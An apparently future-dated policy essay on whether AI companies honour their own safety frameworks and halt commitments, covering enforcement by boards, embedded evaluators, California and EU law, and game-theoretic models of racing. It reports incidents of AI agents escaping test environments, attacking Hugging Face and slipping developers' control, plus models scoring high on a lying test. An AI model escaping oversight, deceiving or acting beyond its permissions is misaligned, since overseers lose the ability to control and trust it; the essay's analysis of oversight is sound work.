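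Lateness is harder to prove, because a company can dispute whether a new report was due. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the Midas Project, which runs the publication, asked Google for these evaluations.

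Outsiders had reason to question Google about Deep Think because its score on a public benchmark rose sharply without a new safety report. Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the release, it published a model card for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on that model, which would mean that users had it for a week before the model card came out. This is plausible but unconfirmed, and longer reasoning may explain part of the rise in the score. If Google did test the update before release, only the publication was late.

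### Thresholds that a company decides it has not met

The clearest case of a company exceeding its own limit involved a numerical limit set by xAI. In August 2025, six months after the deadline it had accepted at the Seoul summit, xAI published a full framework that set a limit of 50 percent on MASK, a test of lying. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that scored 71.9 percent on the test.

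xAI's answer was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. There is something to this, since MASK tests what a model tells people, and a coding model spends most of its time writing code. But a programming agent that lies about what it has done could be more dangerous than a chatbot that lies, because it can act on a computer. If xAI wanted the exception, it could have written it into the framework a week earlier. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, just inside the limit. In June 2026 it removed the numerical limit from its framework without publishing an account of the change. An outsider could have caught the first problem by comparing two published numbers, which is no longer possible under the new text.

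When a commitment doesn't include a number, people argue about what its words mean. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "high" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards at that level against misalignment, meaning a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place.

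Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI disputed this. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. Its Safety Advisory Group agreed, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. Critics including Mowshowitz and Steven Adler did not find the wording ambiguous.

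OpenAI treated doubt differently in the two halves of this decision. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "high" level for cybersecurity, but took the precautions anyway. OpenAI also had no definitive evidence about long periods of independent work, but concluded that those safeguards weren't needed. The company may have had better evidence on the second question than it published. But when a company gives itself the benefit of the doubt on one threshold and not on another, outsiders have a good reason to ask why. OpenAI also clarified the rule in the same document where it applied it, which is another warning sign.

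After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for large-scale internal use.

A company can reach a convenient conclusion without anyone acting in bad faith. Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" under the old rules, because any other answer could have meant a costly slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Outsiders should probably look most closely at a finding of "not met" when a release depends on it, and ask what result would have led to the opposite finding.

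### Shortened tests and lapsed monitoring

Shortened testing is harder to detect than a missing report. The company still publishes a system card, and the scores may look normal or even reassuring, because testers with less time find fewer dangerous abilities. Some of Anthropic's early tests lacked basic techniques, and outsiders learned this only because Anthropic disclosed it.

This would be easier to detect if each system card stated when testers first got the final model, when they finished, how many attempts they made at each task and which techniques they used to draw out its abilities. If testing took six weeks for one model and four days for the next, a reader could ask why. There might be a good reason, such as faster automated tests. Outside testers could also report how long they had, but Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators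 publish their findings without interference.

People may discover lapses in monitoring only when someone is harmed. In November 2026, the California Attorney General's Office alleged in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI had failed to follow its own internal policies while testing dangerous models. The suit concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it constantly monitored such tests, but it missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

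These are allegations, and OpenAI has given a less damning account, saying that its monitoring before the incident focused on the activities it considered riskiest. That is still less than constant oversight. The complaint also states that OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number came out because a victim noticed the attack and an investigator had the power to demand answers, and it could not have been found by comparing framework texts.

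### Who keeps watch

The Midas Project's Watchtower is the most directly useful tracker. It logs alleged violations of AI companies' safety policies and changes to those policies, including unannounced changes. Other projects cover some of the same material. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* catalogues what the twelve published policies contain. Free Systems' *Model Cards* compares what developers disclose about their models and where their reporting has gaps. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* automatically detects changes in the documents it archives from 59 AI platforms, although much of what it tracks concerns privacy and terms of use.

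An automatic alert can show within hours that a text has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change matters. The trackers also can't settle disputes. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, so its accusations are best read alongside the companies' replies, as in the Codex case, where both sides argued over the same few words.

Trackers that publicise only broken promises can also reward companies for promising little. xAI's numerical limit made its lapse easy to prove, while a company that had promised only to "consider" honesty would have escaped criticism. Trackers could reduce this problem by recording how precise each promise was and by treating the removal of a testable limit as seriously as a failure to meet it.

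## Making a halt binding

An outsider who proves that a company has broken its own framework still can't make the company halt. Someone with authority over the company has to give the order, and in nearly every case so far that has been its own management. The table lists who else might give it. The speeds are rough estimates because few of these enforcers work to a fixed deadline.

| Enforcer | What it can stop | On what evidence | How fast | Who can overrule it |
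|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board | Anything the company does | Mostly what executives show it | Days | Trustees and shareholders, by replacing directors |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | A release | Mostly what OpenAI's staff show it | Days | Not clear from public documents |
| Whistleblowers | Nothing directly | What they see at work | Weeks or months | Nobody has to act on their report |
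| Embedded evaluators | Nothing | Internal data and interviews | Weeks or months | The company, which can withhold or redact evidence |
| California, under its AI law | Nothing, though it can seek fines | A breach of the company's own framework | Months | Courts |
| European Commission | Sales in the EU | Its own evaluation of a model | Months | EU courts |
| US Commerce Department | Access to a model | Its own judgement | At once | The president, and courts only in narrow cases |
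| A judge in a civil suit | Possibly development itself | Evidence from both sides | Months, or weeks for an interim order | Higher courts |

### Boards, trustees and committees

A company's board can order the chief executive to halt anything, and can fire them for refusing. But directors usually meet only a few times a year, and most of what they know about a model comes from the executives who want to release it. No board could have met in the two and a half hours that OpenAI's model kept running in September. Directors are better placed to decide whether to release a model or whether the company has met a restart condition, because those decisions can wait a week.

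The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have mostly indirect power over a halt. They choose some of the directors, but except in the one case where they must approve a Risk Report, they could stop a model only by persuading the board or changing its members. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Investors losing money from a long halt could therefore, in principle, weaken the trustees who supported it.

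Since September 2024, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has been able to delay a release until the company deals with the committee's safety concerns. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power is unusual because most oversight bodies can only check whether a company followed its rules.

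The committee's power covers releases, but several of the dangerous events of 2026 happened during training or testing. The committee also has a smaller role in changing the rules. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promised to present material updates to the committee "for oversight", which doesn't clearly allow the committee to reject them. If OpenAI published the committee's decision with each halt and restart, outsiders could see whether the committee ever uses its power.

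### What whistleblowers add

Employees can notice a skipped test or a self-serving interpretation of a threshold that outsiders couldn't detect by comparing published documents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects some employees who report such problems. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), companies must give staff who handle the risk of serious incidents a clear notice of their rights every year, and whistleblowers are entitled to monthly updates on the investigation.

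A monthly update is frequent enough for an inquiry into whether a company has neglected its safeguards for half a year, but far too slow when a model is misbehaving now. The whistleblower cannot order a halt in either case. Late amendments also narrowed the protection by removing contractors, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Embedded evaluators may see as much as the staff do, but they are probably not protected either, because they work for outside organisations.

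### What embedded evaluators can do

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and its training process. He called this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. He did not propose letting the evaluators stop a training run, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

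Anthropic began giving this access to a team from METR a month later, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which said it was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices, and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

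These terms are better than the earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. But giving reviewers more access also gives a company more to redact. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied unreleased models' scores and internal training data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and which findings depended on it.

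Anthropic's worry about helping other developers is serious, since publishing details of how to speed up progress would defeat the purpose of the assessment. But readers still had to trust METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). A regulator with security clearance could read the full evidence without publishing it, which would remove most of the conflict between these two concerns.

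The assessment also shows how slow this kind of check can be. METR had access from 12 August to 29 October and published on 5 November, 85 days after it began. A company producing a new generation of models every four weeks would have built three in that time. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests.

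Even an evaluator with the power to order a halt would need a standard to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that companies don't usually make claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. METR's result illustrates the difficulty. In its main analysis, a capability index for Anthropic's models had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. If a rule required a halt at a factor of 2, METR could not have determined from these figures whether the threshold had been reached, and the outcome would have depended on who got the benefit of the doubt.

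Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests starting with a developer's specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify and report on publicly. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. A company could give them weight by contract. It could agree to halt an activity automatically if evaluators find in writing that a key safety claim about it is false. Only a published board vote could restart the activity, so the board could still overrule the evaluators but could not ignore them in private.

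Reports can put pressure on a company without any such contract. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cotra of METR, who interpreted METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic published its own disclosure five days after METR's report. The company may have planned it anyway, but the timing is unlikely to have been entirely unrelated.

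### Why the comparison with bank examiners is incomplete

Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that those examiners are there only because the government requires it. Without that requirement, he expects something closer to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose books it approved before Enron collapsed. He argues that evaluators who earn much less than the engineers they work beside will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, while those who earn as much will depend on that income. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who wrote that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

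The last point matters most. METR's recent work has been more independent than the Enron comparison suggests. METR found Anthropic's February argument inadequate and questioned whether the company had crossed a threshold. But Anthropic could end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding and face nothing worse than bad publicity.

US banking law separates inspecting a bank, ordering it to stop a practice, and reviewing that order, and AI law could copy this. Examiners inspect the bank and report to their agency. If the agency decides that an unsafe practice is likely to seriously weaken the bank before normal proceedings can finish, it can issue a temporary order to stop, which takes effect as soon as the bank receives it. The bank then has ten days to ask a federal court to set the order aside. The evaluators at Anthropic do the examiners' job, but they have no agency to report to that could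 issue such an order.

### California's duty to keep a promise

SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal ones. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these developers must write, publish and comply with a framework, and review it at least once a year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A developer that does not follow its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

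The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) does not oblige a company to halt. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and storing a model, so a company's framework has to deal with more than releases. But the company chooses its own thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. It can also remove a promise to halt, as long as it explains why within a month.

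Lawmakers in California and New York have tried to go further. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in the original RAISE Act in 2025, but dropped it from the final version. New York law now requires frameworks and system cards, much like California's, and leaves the decision to stop with the company. Calling either law a limit on dangerous AI is therefore misleading, although both make a company's own limits harder to ignore.

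The fine is small. A company at the $500 million revenue floor earns $1 million in under 18 hours. If a halt costs H, the fine is F and the chance of having to pay it is q, then a company that cares only about money will halt when

q × F > H

Even a certain fine of $1 million justifies only a very short halt, unless prosecutors can count many violations. The maximum fine was $10 million until the California Legislature cut it. A company found to have broken the law would also lose customers, recruits and trust, which probably deters companies more than the fine does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported in August that OpenAI had asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed.

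### Does the law reward vague promises?

A duty to keep one's own promises favours vague ones, which are harder to break, and lawyers will tend to recommend them.

Companies' responses fit this argument. OpenAI meets California's requirement with its Frontier Governance Framework, while its promise to "halt further development" is in the Preparedness Framework. A court might consider both documents, but the firmest halt clause seems to be outside the one the state can most directly enforce. Anthropic also wrote a separate document for the California law. But the companies may have written separate documents simply because the law requires things the older frameworks lack, and many clauses were vague long before the law took effect.

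OpenAI could answer The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex by saying that the wording was ambiguous. It had less room to argue this in response to the group's complaint that Forlini reported, because it had specifically promised to give each model a risk tier.

The best test so far is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The complaint's caption cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Part of the case depends on what OpenAI promised, because the state alleges that the company misled the public about its oversight of dangerous tests. A vaguer assurance would have been safer for OpenAI on that point. But a public nuisance claim concerns the danger a company creates, whatever it has promised, so OpenAI could not have avoided that part of the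 case by writing a weaker framework.

The argument is mostly right about laws like SB 53, but it is a reason to add to them, not repeal them. A law could require every framework to include, for example, at least one measurable trigger for each danger and a named activity that stops when the trigger is met. A company would then gain much less from vague wording.

The suit also shows how slowly courts move. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July. The state announced a formal investigation in August, served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued in mid-November. By then, OpenAI had stopped, secured and restarted much of the work. The state is seeking an injunction and an order to end the nuisance, which could still restrict how OpenAI runs such tests. A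 judge would have to word that order carefully. In the complaint, the state criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards from the models it experiments on, but researchers often have to do this to find out what a model can do. Requiring better containment would be safer than banning the tests.

### What the European Union can stop

The EU comes closer to a duty to stop. Under the code of practice that accompanies its AI Act, a signatory may continue developing, selling or using one of the most capable models only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. This proof-of-safety rule covers development as well as release. Its weakness is that each company defines "acceptable" in its own framework, and OpenAI's definition sets no numerical limit. The code is voluntary, but the Act is binding, and following the code is the simplest way to show compliance with the Act.

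Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate a model itself, require a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation and large enough to affect a decision about a release.

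The Commission's power to stop a model is tied to the European market, so it is much weaker against a training run in Texas. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which may protect the kind of work in which OpenAI's agents escaped. That exemption could soon be tested. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over such incidents.

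The Commission also has to find out that an incident has happened. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the research institute LawAI, explains that the duty to report serious incidents depends on how the Act defines a serious incident. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, which hosts shared software, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. California's law has a similar gap, because late amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. A model escaping without doing damage may be the most useful warning a regulator could get, but such a definition may not require anyone to report it.

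### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US government has shown that it can act much faster. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic did not restore them until 1 July. No safety framework had ever led to a halt like this, imposed from outside the company.

Export controls have serious faults as a basis for future halts. They restrict who may receive a technology. They were not designed to decide whether an AI model is safe, and they contain no safety standard that a company could try to meet. The law behind them also exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary procedures for reviewing agency actions in US courts, so a company that thinks an order is mistaken has to rely mainly on persuading the officials who issued it.

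An executive order from the same month had called for voluntary testing before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, described the result as licensing in practice. An unwritten licence is hard for outsiders to check. They can see that a model has disappeared and come back, but not what the company had to show in between, so they cannot tell whether the decision was about safety, business or politics.

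### What Anthropic asked Congress for

Two days before that order, Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to block models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that frontier models should be treated like aircraft, with mandatory tests and an authority that can block or reverse a release. An approved third party would test each model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, but Amodei wanted this power limited to these four areas and protected against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

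Other parts of the proposal would make the blocking power easier to use. According to The Decoder, developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from shopping for a lenient one. Quartz (2026) reported that fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations. That would correct the main weakness of California's fine. But like most of the laws, the blocking power covers deployment and not training.

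By October Anthropic seemed to want the government to have a weaker power to block models. Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

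This test is a proof-of-danger rule, under which the government must prove the danger. Officials could not have met it on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, because doubt about a model is not evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The word "imminent" also excludes slower dangers. If thieves stole a model's weights, they might need months to remove its safeguards and use it. By the time the risk was imminent, blocking the developer's own release would no longer help.

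Anthropic understandably wanted a judge involved after losing two models for 19 days to an order it could hardly challenge. But a court can protect a company without approving every halt beforehand. The banking rule would suit this case better. Officials could block a model at once on evidence of likely serious harm, the company could go to court within ten days, and the order would have to include a written reason and a restart condition when issued.

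In November Amodei went further and listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing the frontier, and speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The speed limits would restrict development directly. A law would still have to specify the limit and who measures it, and METR's wide range for Anthropic's acceleration suggests that this will be hard.

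### A lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to halt further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders, who have warned that the technology could threaten humanity.

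The suit goes further than any regulator has, since it targets development itself and would stop five competitors together. Its chances look poor. Since 2004, private parties suing under California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm has not happened yet. The attorney general does not have to show such a loss. A judge would also need to decide, with no agreed standard, which models count as the most advanced and what evidence would justify lifting the ban.

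Using the leaders' warnings as evidence also carries a risk. If an honest statement about danger can become the basis for a ban, lawyers will advise executives to make fewer such statements, just as they advise against precise promises. Still, it is reasonable to ask why a company should be free to continue with something its own chief executive describes as a possible threat to humanity.

### Who should write the limits

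Most of the rules described here started with the companies. Anthropic helped pass California's law and has drafted its own federal proposal. Karpf grants that Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic. He expects the company to revise them when they get in its way, and would prefer that regulators enforce existing law more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he thought were hurting startups. In regulatory capture, an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Unlike Karpf, who fears rules so light that large companies will hardly notice them, Sacks feared that only large companies could afford to comply.

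Sacks's charge doesn't fit California's law well, because the law's strictest duties start at $500 million in revenue and few startups come near that. It applies better to mandatory testing above a fixed compute threshold, which smaller developers will reach as chips get cheaper. The court test in the leaked bill supports Karpf's charge, because it would have made it harder for the government to stop Anthropic's models. The proposal for fines based on revenue counts against his charge, because such fines would cost Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

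Regulators would struggle to write good limits without AI companies, which know much more about their models. In the nuclear industry, operators propose the specifications for a plant and the regulator decides whether to approve them. AI companies could likewise keep drafting halt clauses, provided that someone else could reject a weak one and order the halt if the company didn't. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The proposal would be much more useful if it also named an agency that could act on the evaluators' findings.

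## What competition does to a company that halts

Companies' own managers ordered nearly all the halts of 2026, and they had to consider what their rivals would do in the meantime. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support an international way of slowing AI development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two companies would both be safer if they slowed down together, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does.

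That describes long halts better than short ones. A company with a three-month lead can stop for a few weeks and still be ahead when it resumes.

### How long a company can afford to halt

This model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A company leads its closest rival by L months and finds a flaw in its next AI model that would take T months to fix. Halting to fix it is worth B, because it avoids the losses an accident would cause, but costs c a month in wasted staff and computer time. With probability r, the rival responds by halting for the same time, and the gap between them stays the same. Otherwise, the company also loses v for each month by which its lead shrinks or it falls behind, plus F if it loses first place, because some customers always buy the best model.

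The company's expected gain from halting is

B − cT − (1 − r)vT, if T is no longer than L

B − cT − (1 − r)(vT + F), if T is longer than L

Suppose the lead is three months and the flaw has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that would cost the company $30 billion, so B is $3 billion. Let c be $0.2 billion, v $0.5 billion and F $5 billion. The table shows the company's gain or loss in billions of dollars.

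| Length of halt | Rival never follows | Rival follows with 50% probability | Rival follows with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | +1.6 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| 4 months | −4.8 | −1.3 | +1.5 |
| 6 months | −6.2 | −2.2 | +1.0 |

If the rival never follows, a halt of exactly three months still gains the company $0.9 billion. If the halt lasts one day longer, the company loses first place and the gain becomes a loss of about $4.1 billion. Halting therefore stops being worthwhile for the company when the halt outlasts its lead. A four-month halt is worthwhile only if the rival is more than 69 percent likely to follow.

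The sudden drop comes from F. If customers didn't care who was first, the company could halt alone for about 4.3 months before it lost money. The model also assumes the rival halts only in response. If the rival were going to stop anyway, the company would be tempted to keep going and extend its lead.

The company counts only its own losses. If the accident would cost the world $300 billion in total, fixing the flaw is worth $30 billion to the world, far more than the $4.8 billion the company loses by halting for four months. But the world gains much less if the rival takes the lead and releases a model with the same flaw.

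A halt is also worth little if the company can't learn anything during it. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous model might behave. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But he estimates that the leading US companies are only a few months apart, so in this model of competition, none of them could take that year alone without falling behind.

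### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written years before any company had a safety framework, models a similar problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the team's safety level. If it doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

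A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper derives the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices that no team would want to change on its own.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

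s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

The second team would have to cut its safety level to just below s − Δ to overtake a leader with safety level s. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the second team, while losing would be worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e. If s were any higher, the second team would have a reason to lower its safety level and overtake the leader.

When e is 1, the leader can maintain a level of safety equal to its lead, much as the company in the first model can halt for up to L months. When e is 0.5, it can maintain twice that level, because the second team is less willing to risk a disaster to win.

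The paper's formulas also show how the danger changes with the number of teams and what they know. These are the chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
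| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every case. More enmity between teams also raises it, except when there are two teams and nobody knows any team's capability, in which case the risk is zero whatever the level of enmity. The paper therefore suggests building trust between teams or encouraging them to merge. But merging has its own dangers because it reduces competition, which Altman and Brockman argue in their November essay gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

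Teams take the fewest risks when nobody knows how capable any team is. If everyone knows, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead. This complicates stopping commitments, because outsiders need information about a company's models to check whether it should halt, and rivals can use the same information to see how close they are. But Armstrong and colleagues warned that secrecy can also make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

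The race in the paper happens once and has a single winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The real race is more forgiving because several companies sell their models at the same time, and second place can still be worth billions. It is also more dangerous, because a company that is behind can cause a disaster too, even before it releases anything.

### What changes when a halt is public

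In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to back down, as long as the other side can see it. The political scientist James Fearon used a related idea in 1994 to explain international crises. Voters may punish a leader who makes a public threat and then retreats, a penalty known as an "audience cost". This makes the threat more believable, because a bluffing leader would be less willing to risk the penalty. Political scientists still dispute how large these costs are.

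An AI company that publicly promises to halt risks angering its staff, customers and regulators if it backs down. Anthropic faced some backlash of this kind in February 2026, when it dropped its pause commitment and critics accused it of breaking its word.

A company that breaks its promise to halt pays the full cost only if people notice. Suppose the four-month halt would cost the company $4.8 billion if the rival never followed, and openly dropping the promise would cost it $6 billion in lost trust. The company would rather halt than retreat openly. But it could quietly reinterpret the threshold and carry on. If outsiders had a 30 percent chance of noticing and punished this as harshly as an open retreat, it would cost $1.8 billion on average, less than halting or retreating openly. Halting would be the cheapest option only if the chance of detection were above 80 percent, or above 40 percent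 if people punished a hidden retreat twice as harshly as an open one.

Critics can make quiet erosion more attractive to companies if they fiercely attack those that weaken their commitments openly but miss those that do it quietly. Even people who think Anthropic should have kept its pause commitment therefore have a reason to give it some credit for removing the commitment publicly.

When a company halts publicly, rivals also learn how long they have to catch up, customers may look for a supplier with a clearer schedule, and investors may wonder what else is wrong. But a rival has to know about the halt to follow it. Suppose announcing the two-month halt costs the company $0.5 billion in lost orders. The announcement is worth that loss only if it makes the rival at least 50 percent likely to halt too. Below that, a company that cares only about money would still halt, but secretly.

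If a company discloses a halt only after it ends, as OpenAI did with its two-week pause in August, rivals have less time to exploit the halt but no chance to match it. The company could reduce this problem by telling a government agency or an outside evaluator as soon as it halts, who could then ask rivals to consider halting too.

Managers who believe in a capability limit can still erode it quietly. They may have promised to halt when their company was small and a halt would have cost little. By the time they reach the limit, the company may earn billions, and they may sincerely believe that it is more careful than its rivals, so giving up the lead looks bad for the world as well as for the company. If a test result is ambiguous, they have strong reasons to accept the interpretation that lets them continue. Each new interpretation can seem minor compared with a halt, so they may never halt,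 even though they still believe in the promise.

### What the halts of 2026 cost

How much a company loses from a halt depends heavily on which activity stops. A training halt leaves current products on sale, so the company loses time and may waste some computing power, but keeps its customers. A release halt also leaves older models on sale, and the company loses only the extra revenue a new one would have brought in. Only an order to withdraw existing models, like the one Anthropic received in June, cuts off sales the company is already making.

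Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. A training halt would have put none of that at immediate risk. If a held-back model would have raised revenue by 10 percent, a release halt would cost about $18.5 million a day, or $259 million over two weeks. Withdrawing every product for two weeks would cost about $2.6 billion. The estimates for a release halt probably overstate the harm, because some customers would wait for the delayed model. The estimate for a full withdrawal may understate it, because customers who lost a working product might never come back.

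OpenAI's August halt mainly affected training, and work on customer products continued. According to Fortune, it was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI has published few figures on the cost. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. A company of Anthropic's size takes in that much revenue in between half an hour and two hours.

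The delay probably cost much more. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and Constantin reports that it described the September halt as coming "at a real competitive cost". It gave no figure for either. The new monitoring is a continuing expense, with an overhead of about 20 percent on the models it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI will not pass this on to customers. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its work it monitors. If a tenth of its computing power went to monitored models, the overhead would be about 2 percent of the total.

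The effect on releases was moderate. Altman said in August that new models would still come out soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Astra was on sale about five weeks after OpenAI first disclosed that it might have critical hacking abilities, although outsiders don't know when it would otherwise have appeared. OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In the model's terms, these look like short halts, which a company can sustain even if no rival follows.

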